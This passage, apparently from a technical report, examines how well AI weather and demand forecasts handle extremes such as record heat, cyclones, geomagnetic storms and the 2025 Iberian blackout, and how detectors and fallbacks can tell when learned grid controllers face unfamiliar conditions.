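Wessel and colleagues made a more independent check, using thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's Brier score for heat records by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, and GenCast improved on it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that AI ensembles are ahead on record heat. Every current forecast is still limited, though, since 50–52% of the station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted, and 62–63% were hotter than any member of ECMWF's predicted.

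The results on heat seem to conflict mostly because of comparisons between an average and a single simulation, and because different reconstructions were used as the truth. Neither explains the result of the cyclone experiment, which compared two versions of the same model that differed only in their training data. But that experiment removed strong storms everywhere from the training data, whereas a local heat record may resemble weather the model has learned from elsewhere. AI ensembles can therefore be better at forecasting record heat and still be unable to forecast an event unlike anything in their training data.

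### Peak winds and sudden fronts

AI forecasts are less reliable for extreme wind. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, on tropical cyclones in 2025. FGN located the storm better than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of the 41 cyclones they could score, but underestimated peak winds.

This matters for wind power because many turbines shut down to protect themselves at around 25 metres per second. If the forecast is 23 and the actual wind is 27, an operator who expects full output from a wind farm may get none.

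The training data explain part of the weakness, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Better data may help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on global weather data and a database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as forecasts leading operational models issued at least a day later.

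Messori and colleagues describe a similar difference between forecasts of position and strength for the cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, where the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, in which the front moved too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce how sharply the temperature dropped. An operator could have used the AI forecast to decide when to have extra power stations ready, but not how many.

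### Geomagnetic storms

Geomagnetic storms are harder to forecast because there are so few severe ones to learn from. The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in over 20 years. Grandin, Bruus and colleagues (2024), in *The Gannon Storm*, note that one widely used aurora model was fitted to storms up to 8+ on a scale that ends at 9, and this storm reached 9. People reported the aurora much closer to the equator than such models predicted. Grandin and colleagues expect AI models to have similar trouble, because their training data contains few extreme conditions.

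Guastavino, Legnaro and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Could Have Predicted All Space Weather Events*, ran three AI models on the storm after it had happened and reached a far more optimistic conclusion. The first model used magnetic images of the Sun to predict solar flares. Its training and validation data ended in 2017, so May 2024 was a held-out test for this model. It predicted the strongest flares and gave one false alarm, on 6–7 May.

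The second model, which combined a neural network with a drag equation, predicted that the plasma cloud would take 44.21 hours to reach the Earth. It took 44.23 hours, about a minute longer. The model's own uncertainty was 3.2 hours either way, so that precision was partly luck. The researchers also had to choose which of five plasma clouds to follow. They picked the last one, which had absorbed the others according to simulations, and a forecaster would have needed to make the same choice in advance.

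The third model predicted the strength of the storm an hour ahead and followed its onset and recovery well. One hour is useful, though New Zealand's electricity industry has asked for two. A stricter test would freeze all three models and their inputs before a storm, and also run them through the quiet months to check for false alarms.

A model can learn something about space weather from other fields. Wu, Yu and Yang (2026), in *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization*, trained a general forecasting model on data such as river flows, traffic and power systems, but no space weather. When they gave it five similar past cases from space weather, it forecast better than a simple average of those cases. In an unprecedented storm, there would be no close past case to give it.

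Even with a perfect forecast of overall storm strength, a grid operator would not know which transformers were in danger. Wilkerson, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*, compared induced currents at 47 sites and found an average correlation of only about 0.3 between pairs of sites. They could estimate each site's peak current from its latitude and the conductivity of the ground. But the slope of that relationship was about half as steep for a storm in October 2024, so a rule fitted to one storm would have been badly wrong for the other.

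### Prediction efficiency

Physics-based models did poorly in May 2024 too. Wilkerson and colleagues took three large simulations of the Earth's magnetic surroundings, which start from measurements of the solar wind, and compared the results with magnetometers on the ground. They scored them by prediction efficiency:

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (m_t - p_t)^2}{\sum_t (m_t - \bar m)^2}$$

Here $m_t$ is the measured value at time $t$, $p_t$ is the predicted value and $\bar m$ is the average of the measurements. A perfect prediction scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

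A simulation called MAGE scored −3.5 on average, and another, SWMF, scored −0.68. By this measure, predicting the storm's average value throughout would have been closer to the measurements than either simulation, although nobody knows that average until the storm is over.

A model with a negative score can still be useful. For example, if the measured disturbance is 100, 300, 500 and 300 nanotesla in four successive hours and a model predicts exactly twice as much each time, the squared errors add up to 440,000. The squared differences from the average add up to 80,000, so the prediction efficiency is −4.5. The model has the timing and shape exactly right, and halving its output would give a perfect score. MAGE consistently predicted too much and SWMF too little. Wilkerson and colleagues suggest that a scaling factor could help if the same pattern holds across many storms.

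Physics-based calculations were much more accurate when they started from the magnetic field measured on the ground. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large US power company, calculated induced currents at four sites from such measurements and details of its own grid, with prediction efficiencies of 0.43 to 0.65. A simpler model without details of the real grid scored between −36.77 and 0.59 across 43 sites. New Zealand's model, which closely matched the measured peak at one transformer, also used magnetic measurements. Its success shows that physical models can calculate currents from a known disturbance, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast the disturbance.

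### Electricity demand

A demand forecast can fail even when the weather forecast is perfect, because the model also has to learn how people respond to the weather. During the spring 2020 lockdowns, the weather was unremarkable, but electricity demand fell by 15% or more in several European countries, and weekday demand began to resemble Sunday demand. Models that relied on temperature and the calendar kept predicting normal working days.

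Forecasters responded by giving more weight to recent data. In France, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude continuously updated their models with new data and used the pattern from Italy, which had locked down earlier, to anticipate the change in France. Both methods reduced the errors considerably. Similar transfer between regions may have helped with the Dubai rainfall, but in this case people had to recognise that Italy was the right place to look. In Britain, demand fell so low that the grid risked having too much generation, so the system operator paid small wind and solar sites to switch off and arranged for the Sizewell B nuclear plant to run at half output.

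Severe cold can produce errors in the other direction. Before the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT's planners estimated that extreme conditions could push demand in Texas to about 67 GW. ERCOT later estimated that demand during the February 2021 freeze would have reached about 77 GW without power cuts. Many power stations also failed in the cold, and ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20 GW. Messori and colleagues cite two studies of how well AI models forecast the weather in that freeze. In one, Aurora matched a US physics-based model a day ahead but did worse a week ahead. In the other, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat the physics-based model HRES at several lead times.

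The December 2022 cold front was part of a storm that surprised operators further east. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, forecast a peak of about 127 GW for 23 December, but demand reached about 135 GW. Few past days had combined such a sudden drop in temperature with the start of the Christmas holiday. PJM called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use, ordered power stations to run at maximum output and asked the public to save electricity. It avoided cutting anyone off, but the Tennessee Valley Authority had to cut off customers for the first time in its history. The forecast error was only part of the problem, because PJM also lost more than 45 GW of generation to breakdowns and fuel shortages.

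Data recorded during such storms can bias the next model. During forced power cuts, meters record the electricity that customers receive, which is less than they would have used. Unless engineers correct the data, a model trained on them will learn that demand levels off in extreme cold, when it is still rising.

Better weather forecasts solve only part of this. In the −15 °C example, at 50 MW a degree, a forecast 3 °C too warm would have added 150 MW of error, half as much as not knowing about the backup heaters.

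### When to trust, blend or set aside a learned forecast

An operator can reasonably rely on an AI ensemble to forecast temperature over the next few days, including record heat, if its past forecasts have closely matched readings from local weather stations. A single AI forecast is a poor basis for emergency decisions because it may be an average of possible outcomes, which can obscure a serious risk. If bringing a standby power station into service costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million, it is worth doing whenever the chance of needing it exceeds 5%. The operator therefore needs to know the probability of extreme demand, even when it is small.

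Messori and colleagues describe a study that compared ECMWF's physics-based and AI forecasts in this way for extreme temperature and wind. The physics-based forecast, HRES, caught more of the extremes and was worth more where protection was cheap compared with the loss. The AI model gave fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection was expensive. Standby power is usually cheap compared with a blackout, so an operator should hesitate to drop the physics-based forecast just because the AI one has a better average score.

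A utility can also train its demand model to predict, instead of the average, a level that demand should exceed on only one day in 20. This corrects for squared-error training, but it doesn't make up for missing data. On the −15 °C night, the forecast would still have been far too low, even with a margin learned from the records.

For peak winds, heavy rain and sudden fronts, combining a physics-based model with statistical or AI methods usually works better. Forecasters can correct a physics-based forecast statistically, as Wessel and colleagues did with ECMWF's ensemble, or use an AI model to predict the large-scale weather and a physics-based model to fill in the local detail. Messori and colleagues report that the second method extended useful forecasts of extreme rain in the North China floods of July 2023 from 3 days to 8.5. They found that hybrids brought some of the largest and most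 consistent gains in the literature, though skill can still fall in atypical conditions.

Operators should set a learned forecast aside when they know something it depends on has changed and no similar case is available. A demand model has no basis for predicting consumption in a district that has just lost power, and a model trained on moderate geomagnetic storms has little basis for predicting an extreme one. In a geomagnetic storm, operators can use live magnetic measurements and the grid's actual layout to calculate the currents the storm induces in the grid. For demand, they can work from the latest meter readings, choose comparable days by hand and hold extra reserve.

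Weather services still need their physics-based models. AI weather models generally rely on them for training data and for the starting conditions of each forecast (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026). This dependence also limits the protection offered by blending AI and physics-based forecasts. If a fault corrupts the starting conditions, the two forecasts may agree and both be wrong.

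## Can a controller tell that conditions are unfamiliar?

An operator who knows that a district has lost power can stop using the demand model. For a learned controller to hand over control automatically, software has to make that decision, often within seconds and using only the grid's readings and the controller itself. Researchers have several ways to score how unfamiliar a situation is. In tests, these scores identify unusual days well but are much worse at predicting which of those days will make the controller fail.

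### Distance from the training data

The simplest detectors measure how far the current readings are from those in the training data. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for how the readings normally vary together:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of current readings, $\mu$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each one varies and how closely it follows the others. In the hypothetical town where demand rises by 20 MW per degree of cold, demand is normally about 1,200 MW on a 5 °C day. If a general strike cuts it to 1,050 MW, the temperature and the demand are both still within their recorded ranges. But demand is 150 MW below normal for that temperature, or 7.5 times the usual scatter of 20 MW, so the distance is at least 7.5. On most ordinary days, the distance would be below 2.

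A large grid produces thousands of readings, and when each data point contains that many, most points are at similar distances from one another. Engineers therefore often compare a neural network's features instead, which are the smaller set of quantities it calculates from the readings before producing its answer. This can work well. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the airflow around fastback cars. When they gave it estate cars, its uncertainty rose most around the rear, where the shapes differ.

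But a network learns only the features that help with its own task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training hadn't required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so a detector that measured how far an image's features were from those of the training data did barely better than chance at flagging the dogs. A controller trained to relieve overloaded lines might have no feature that separates a saturated transformer from a healthy one.

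### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their answers differ. The models tend to agree where data is plentiful but can diverge elsewhere, as the town's two demand models did by 300 MW at −15 °C. That gap would have been a useful warning, even though actual demand was higher than both forecasts. In an image benchmark, *probly* (2026) found that such ensembles clearly beat a single network at spotting pictures very different from the training data. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off.

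Models can agree even when conditions are unfamiliar, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their disagreement. Five copies of the town's decision-tree model would all forecast about 1,300 MW, and their near-perfect agreement would make the forecast look safe. Tangsali and colleagues warn that an ensemble shows little uncertainty when its members have all settled on similar solutions, even if they share a mistake. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) found that an ensemble was overconfident at the border of its training data. Overconfidence there is a problem because a worsening storm crosses that border before it moves far outside the training data.

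### Margins based on past errors

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a forecast using the model's own record. Engineers keep some data out of training, collect the model's errors on it and choose a margin $q$ large enough to cover, say, 90% of them. If 90% of the town's errors were below 33 MW, a forecast of 1,200 MW becomes a range of 1,167 to 1,233 MW. With a small correction for the number of errors collected, the method guarantees that

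$$P\big(\hat y - q \le y \le \hat y + q\big) \ge 0.9$$

for the next outcome $y$ and forecast $\hat y$, whatever the model and whatever the shape of its errors.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning the new day could be swapped with any earlier day without changing the statistics. A −15 °C night is not exchangeable with milder ones, so a margin learned from milder days would be far too narrow. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) points out that even in stable conditions the guarantee holds only on average. A 90% range may miss on about 36 days a year, and those could all be the coldest days.

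*Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) gives an example from Australia's electricity market, which switched to five-minute settlement in October 2021, on a date known in advance. A 90% prediction range based on errors from before the switch covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

Adaptive versions widen the margin after each miss and narrow it after each success:

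$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(e_t - 0.1)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the town makes hourly forecasts, starts with a 33 MW margin and sets $\gamma$ to 20 MW. Each miss then widens the margin by 18 MW. If the forecast stays 300 MW too low, the margin catches up after 15 misses, by which time the night is over. A larger $\gamma$ would catch up sooner but make the margin swing about on ordinary days.

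Over a long period, this method brings the share of misses to 10%, but it guarantees nothing about the next forecast. Li also tested restarting with only the errors made since the change. After a large simulated shift, the coverage of the resulting ranges was, on average, within 3.5 percentage points of the target by the 50th forecast. Few emergencies allow time for 50 practice forecasts, and restarting also requires knowing when the change happened.

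### What no detector can guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no algorithm can detect every kind of unfamiliar event without further assumptions. This holds however many familiar examples the algorithm collects, and even if familiar and unfamiliar situations never overlap.

Any finite set of records fits endlessly many ideas of what counts as familiar. If a town's records include days at 4.1 °C and 4.3 °C but none at 4.2 °C, the data alone cannot rule out that a 4.2 °C day is completely different. Engineers assume that it isn't, and detection depends on assumptions like this one. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that detection becomes possible if, for example, a minimum gap always separates the familiar from the unfamiliar. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) also proved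 several impossibility theorems, then identified practical conditions in which they do not apply.

The −15 °C night is easy to distinguish from the records because it is 15 degrees colder than any of them. But a geomagnetic storm may not show up in the usual readings at first, in which case a detector that relies on them alone will miss it. Detecting the storm at that stage requires another instrument, such as a magnetometer or a current sensor on the transformer's earth connection.

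### A controller with a built-in detector

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) combines a learned controller with a detector and a fallback. The main tests used a simulated low-voltage grid with 907 connection points. The controller set 102 generators, 13 batteries, 10 capacitor banks and a transformer to keep costs down and stay within the grid's limits.

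Reinforcement learning often uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate the total reward an action will lead to. Zhang trained an ensemble of critics that each predict a whole distribution of possible totals, and used dropout to get several predictions from each. With $B$ predictions in all, the two kinds of uncertainty are

$$U_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\operatorname{Var}(P_b), \qquad U_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\int_0^1 \big[Q_b(\tau)-\bar Q(\tau)\big]^2 d\tau$$

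$P_b$ is one predicted distribution of the total, and $Q_b(\tau)$ is the value that the total has probability $\tau$ of not exceeding under $P_b$. $\bar Q$ is the average of the $Q_b$. The first formula measures the spread within each prediction, and the second measures how far apart the predictions are.

Suppose two critics both predict a total of either 80 or 120, with equal chances. The random part of the variance is 400 and the epistemic part is zero, because the critics agree. If one critic is certain of 80 and the other of 120, the random part is zero and the epistemic part is 400. The total variance is the same in both cases, but only the critics' disagreement is a reason to distrust the controller.

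To decide how much epistemic uncertainty was too much, Zhang created synthetic days with load surges, solar dropouts, price spikes and combinations of these. Zhang then picked out the situations where the learned controller did far worse than a reference controller, and set the threshold so that 90% of them would trigger the fallback. The fallback solves a simplified form of the grid's equations for the current time step and picks the cheapest action within the limits.

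On separate test days, the fallback took control 75.8% of the time. In the critical situations, it removed 94.0% of the excess cost of broken limits and recovered 90.7% of the lost reward. When the threshold covered only 80% of the harmful calibration cases, the fallback took control on 61.5% of days and still removed 88.0% of the excess cost.

Handing over 75.8% of days at random would have removed at most about 76% of the excess on average, leaving at least about 24%. The detector left only 6%, which is a real improvement. But the learned controller was in charge on only about a quarter of the test days, so the result also reflects how well the conventional optimiser performed.

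Zhang calibrated the threshold on invented disturbances and tested everything in simulation, where the optimiser had a correct description of the grid. If a storm brings down lines or corrupts readings, the optimiser might use the wrong layout. The threshold would cover 90% of real harmful cases only if they resembled the invented ones.

### Unfamiliar days that do no harm

Zhang also compared the epistemic score with simpler detectors that measure distance or density in the controller's features. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar day gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

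| Detector | AUROC | Normal days flagged when 95% of unfamiliar days are caught | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with excess cost of broken limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's score, 5 to 11 critics | 0.971–0.986 | 5.8–7.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
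| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The simple detectors spotted unfamiliar days almost as well as the ensemble did. These figures depend partly on the test, because AUROC also reflects how different the chosen unfamiliar cases are from the familiar ones (*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, 2025). The larger difference is in the last two columns, where the simple scores barely predicted which days would harm performance, whereas Zhang's score ranked them moderately well. This is probably because the critics predict reward, so their predictions differ strongly only when the unfamiliar conditions could affect it.

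The pandemic provided a similar test with supply-chain data. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms, on records from before February 2020. Each model gave a set of likely answers that was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. After July 2020, the sets for predicting the sales office still included the right answer 99.9% of the time, but for payment terms the figure fell from 91% to 14%.

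Standard tests for changed data detected a change in all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals had almost no relation to how badly the models failed, with a correlation of at most 0.19. How heavily a model relied on its single most important input predicted the failures better, with a correlation of 0.83, although eight tasks are too few to be sure. Two of the worst failures came from models that relied mainly on the sales document number, and nearly all of those numbers were new in the later period. An adaptive margin restored much of the lost coverage in one of these two tasks, but only by listing 74–89% of the 459 possible answers, too many for a planner to use.

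Unfamiliar conditions may also be harmless because the controller can handle them. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the pole's weight. The pole's movements no longer resembled those in training, but on average the network still kept it upright. Lin and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if the system's predicted path over the next few seconds comes too close to a limit, whether or not the situation looks familiar.

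### Predicting failure directly

A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2024), Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues ran three controllers on a simulated grid with 118 connection points. One did nothing, and the other two combined learned rules for rearranging substations with rules written by engineers. Each controller attempted 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times, with different random events, and together they failed 39,635 times.

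Lehna and colleagues sorted the failures into five types. For the controller that did nothing, the most common type was disconnected lines, at 56% of its failures. For the other two controllers, around 60% of failures came after they had changed the connections at many substations. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the failures, because those runs also lasted longest, which left more time for changes.

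The researchers then trained models to distinguish grid states 5, 15 or 25 minutes before a failure from heavily loaded states that the grid survived. The best model was 87% accurate, based mainly on the length of time that lines had been overloaded. But it misclassified 38% of the states 25 minutes before a failure as survivable. Some of these failures probably gave no sign that early, because a simulated attack on a line can make a stable grid collapse within minutes. Attacks on one line led to 4,057 failures. Once the attacker disconnected it, the rest of the local network overloaded and collapsed in less than 15 minutes, and the controllers had no way to disconnect customers.

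Failure prediction and novelty detection make different mistakes. A failure predictor can raise the alarm on a familiar evening when an overloaded line is about to trip, and raise none on an odd but harmless public holiday. A novelty detector would do the reverse. However, the failure predictor has learned only the kinds of failure in its training data. It could miss a grid collapsing from excess voltage, for example, which might have no overloaded lines. The predictor's accuracy was also 87% on a separate set of scenarios, but these came from the same simulated grid.

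### Twenty-one false alarms for one real one

High accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. In Zhang's tests, the best version of the detector flagged 5.8% of normal days when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. If one day a year is truly unfamiliar, the detector will flag about 21 of the other 364, so there are about 21 false alarms for each true one. The probability that any given alarm is real is

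$$\frac{0.95 \times \frac{1}{365}}{0.95 \times \frac{1}{365} + 0.058 \times \frac{364}{365}} \approx 4.3\%$$

If an unfamiliar day comes once in ten years, operators can expect more than 200 false alarms for each such day. At the same error rate, a detector that checks every five minutes would raise about 17 false alarms on a normal day. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove brief false alarms, but odd weather can keep triggering a detector all afternoon.

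The 87% accuracy in the study by Lehna and colleagues needs the same correction, because half of the states in their sample were just before a failure. If only one check in 1,000 came just before a failure, and the model were right 87% of the time both for those checks and for the rest, it would raise about 150 false alarms for each correct one.

Whether 21 false alarms a year are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If each one only switches the system to a fallback for a day, at an extra cost of $10,000, the total is $210,000 a year, which is cheap protection against a multimillion-dollar blackout. If each alarm also calls a person to the screen, false alarms take up that person's attention too.

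Engineers who design protective relays tend to limit false trips first. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) caps them at 0.1% and then looks for the setting that misses the fewest real faults. Zhang instead fixed the share of harmful cases the detector could miss and accepted however many handovers followed. The 0.1% refers to fractions of a second of electrical signal, so it isn't comparable with a daily rate, but a grid operator could set a limit on false alarms in the same way.

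### Bad readings, real storms and slow drift

A controller can mistake a faulty measurement for an emergency. In August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused short circuits on high-voltage lines. Some solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, wrongly measured the frequency as below 57 Hz, according to National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages*. They disconnected, and the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power. The short circuits had not directly cut off any of the solar plants, according to *1200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. NERC traced the mistake to frequency measurements taken almost instantaneously.

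Checking the reading against the physics of the grid could have exposed the error. In the earlier example of a 30 GW grid that loses a 1.5 GW power station, frequency would take almost ten seconds to fall by 3 Hz even if nothing responded. A reading that shows the same drop in a fraction of a second is far more likely to be wrong. The manufacturers' solution was to add a short delay before disconnecting. Comparing readings from several inverters would have been less reliable, because many of them used the same method and made the same mistake.

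An extreme event can also look like an instrument fault. NASA's ACE satellite normally measures the solar wind on its way to the Earth every 64 seconds. During several intense eruptions, its usual way of tracking the wind's speed stopped working, partly because of radiation from the eruptions (NASA's *Solar Wind Measurements During Intense CMEs from ACE/SWEPAM*). Another mode kept working but gave a reading only about every 33 minutes. A plasma cloud moving at 800 km a second covers the roughly 1.5 million km from the satellite to the Earth in 31 minutes. A grid monitor that treated the missing data as an instrument fault and kept using the last good value could therefore have no warning before the cloud arrived.

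Monitors need to treat lost data as a possible sign of an emergency and check other instruments that the same event is unlikely to disable, such as ground magnetometers for a solar storm. The path-predicting monitor that Lin and colleagues propose would not solve this problem, because it assumes error-free knowledge of the system's state. Deliberate tampering is even harder to detect, since an attacker can choose false readings that look ordinary. In Zhang's simulations, epistemic uncertainty generally rose as attacks on the sensors grew stronger, but the pattern was less regular when the attacker had no access to the model's internals.

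Slow changes may never trigger an alarm. Zhang gives the examples of degrading transformer insulation, corroding connectors and aging cables, each of which changes the grid by amounts that look like noise. Suppose demand in the hypothetical town rises by 5 MW a month, and engineers update the detector's reference data every month but leave the controller alone. The monthly change is only a quarter of the daily scatter, so the detector raises no alarm. After two years, the controller's model of demand is 120 MW too low.

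Engineers can catch gradual drift by comparing monthly averages with the original training data. Averaging 30 days reduces the random scatter from 20 MW to about 4 MW if the daily errors are independent, so a shift of 15 MW stands out after three months. Conformal margins can also follow the drift if engineers give recent errors more weight, a method that Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) developed in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. But a margin that adapts smoothly can hide the deterioration, so operators should track the margin's width. If it has doubled in two years, something has changed even if every reading stayed inside the margin.

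## Can operators take over in time?

A warning is useful only if operators still have time to act on it. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal went from permitted voltages to a complete blackout in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. The investigators' account describes in unusual detail what control room staff knew, what they did and how long each remedy took, though learned controllers play no part in it.

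### How the voltage ran away

Voltage depends on the balance of reactive power, which some equipment produces and other equipment absorbs. A surplus raises voltage and a shortage lowers it. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that a power line does both at once. The amount it produces depends on its voltage and the amount it absorbs depends on its current, so its net production is

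$$Q = B V^2 - 3 X I^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage between the line's conductors, $I$ is the current in each, and $B$ and $X$ are fixed properties of the line. A typical 400 kV line 200 km long produces about 120 Mvar, the unit of reactive power. At 1,000 amperes it absorbs 180 Mvar, so on balance it takes 60 Mvar from the grid. At 500 amperes it absorbs only 45 Mvar and adds 75 Mvar to the grid. Halving the flow on a line therefore pushes voltage up.

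Spain's wind and solar plants added to this effect. The rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output became more lightly loaded. Both changes raised voltage, which could make another plant disconnect.

At 12:32:00, voltages began to rise across Spain. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and some rooftop solar systems disconnected. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* records the voltage at one substation rising from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. The table combines the sequence of events in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) with more exact times from Modern Power Systems'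 *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two sites in Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, a loss of at least 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding begins |
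| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

A direct-current link to France held on until 12:33:24, when the whole system collapsed.

The longest pause in this sequence was the 19 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped. Even that event would have been hard to recognise as the start of a blackout. The transformer tripped because of excess voltage on its 220 kV side, but an operator watching the main transmission voltages would have seen 417.9 kV on its 400 kV side, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV.

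### Why load shedding did not help

Spain's defence plan began disconnecting load when frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, starting with about 2,000 MW of pumps that were moving water uphill for storage. It disconnected another 588 MW of pumps at 49.3 Hz and customers from 49 Hz. These figures come from the transmission operator's own account, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

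The pumps alone used about as much power as the grid had lost by 12:33:18. In an ordinary shortage, disconnecting them might have been enough. But disconnecting load also reduces the flow on lines, which then produce more reactive power than they absorb. It also removes motors that were absorbing reactive power. Voltage rose further, more generators disconnected, and the shortage grew again.

The defence plans worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for shortages of generation. The expert panel's simulations also showed that more spinning generators would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. A learned controller that could only shed load in an emergency, like those researchers trained for slow voltage recovery, would have had no better remedy.

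### Why the reactors came too late

Spain's grid had many shunt reactors, which are large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but control room staff connected and disconnected them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service, and the staff had no time to connect the rest.

Some reactors were out of service because staff had disconnected eight between 12:04 and 12:24, in response to voltage dips during two episodes of oscillation after 12:00. They connected five between 12:26 and 12:28, but only three of these were among the eight. The government's list shows how quickly the right action could change. Staff disconnected a reactor at Morata at 12:24, two minutes after voltages began a general rise, and reconnected it at 12:28.

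That general rise began at 12:22, about four minutes before the first reactor returned to service. In the final rise, the Granada transformer tripped after 57 seconds. Even staff who recognised the danger immediately would have had to act several times faster than they had a few minutes earlier.

The expert panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. A relay could do this without AI, by connecting a reactor whenever voltage stayed above a set level for a second or two. Red Eléctrica places more blame on power stations that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and argues that the grid's own equipment cannot replace the continuous adjustment that generators provide. The two explanations are compatible. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but the reserve would also have had to respond within seconds.

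### The hours when people could act

People had more useful choices earlier. On the evening of 27 April, a power station in Andalusia that was due to help control voltage the next day broke down. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Red Eléctrica used another unit to cover for it overnight, then assessed the grid's security in the morning and decided that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. According to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute, the number of units scheduled to control voltage on 28 April was the lowest of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish electricity companies with a stake in the dispute, paid for the review.

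At 12:03, power, voltage and frequency began to oscillate about once every 1.5 seconds. Staff followed a procedure agreed with the French operator RTE: they connected more lines, reduced exports to France and switched the direct-current link to a fixed power setting. At 12:19, a slower oscillation started, and they cut exports again. The measures stopped both oscillations, but connecting lines and cutting exports raised voltage by leaving less current on each line. Disconnecting reactors to counter the dips had also raised it.

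They then looked for another power station that could control voltage. The quickest one in the south needed 90 minutes to start, and at 12:26 they confirmed it for 14:00. For that plant to help at 12:33, the last time to decide was 11:03, an hour before the first large oscillation.

Accounts differ on whether they had reason to order it by then. Red Eléctrica maintains that nothing at 12:00 could have predicted what followed, but EPRI regards the large, fast voltage swings that morning as a precursor of instability. They differ even on whether voltages were falling at 12:30, as the Spanish government says, or still rising, as Red Eléctrica says. If investigators could not agree on the trend after weeks with the data, staff could hardly have been sure of it at the time.

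Better displays might have helped. Operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied, pv magazine reports. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, and warns that quick switching can outpace software that typically reassesses a grid every 5 or 10 minutes. A hundred actions spread evenly between 9:00 and 12:30 would have changed the grid two to five times between assessments.

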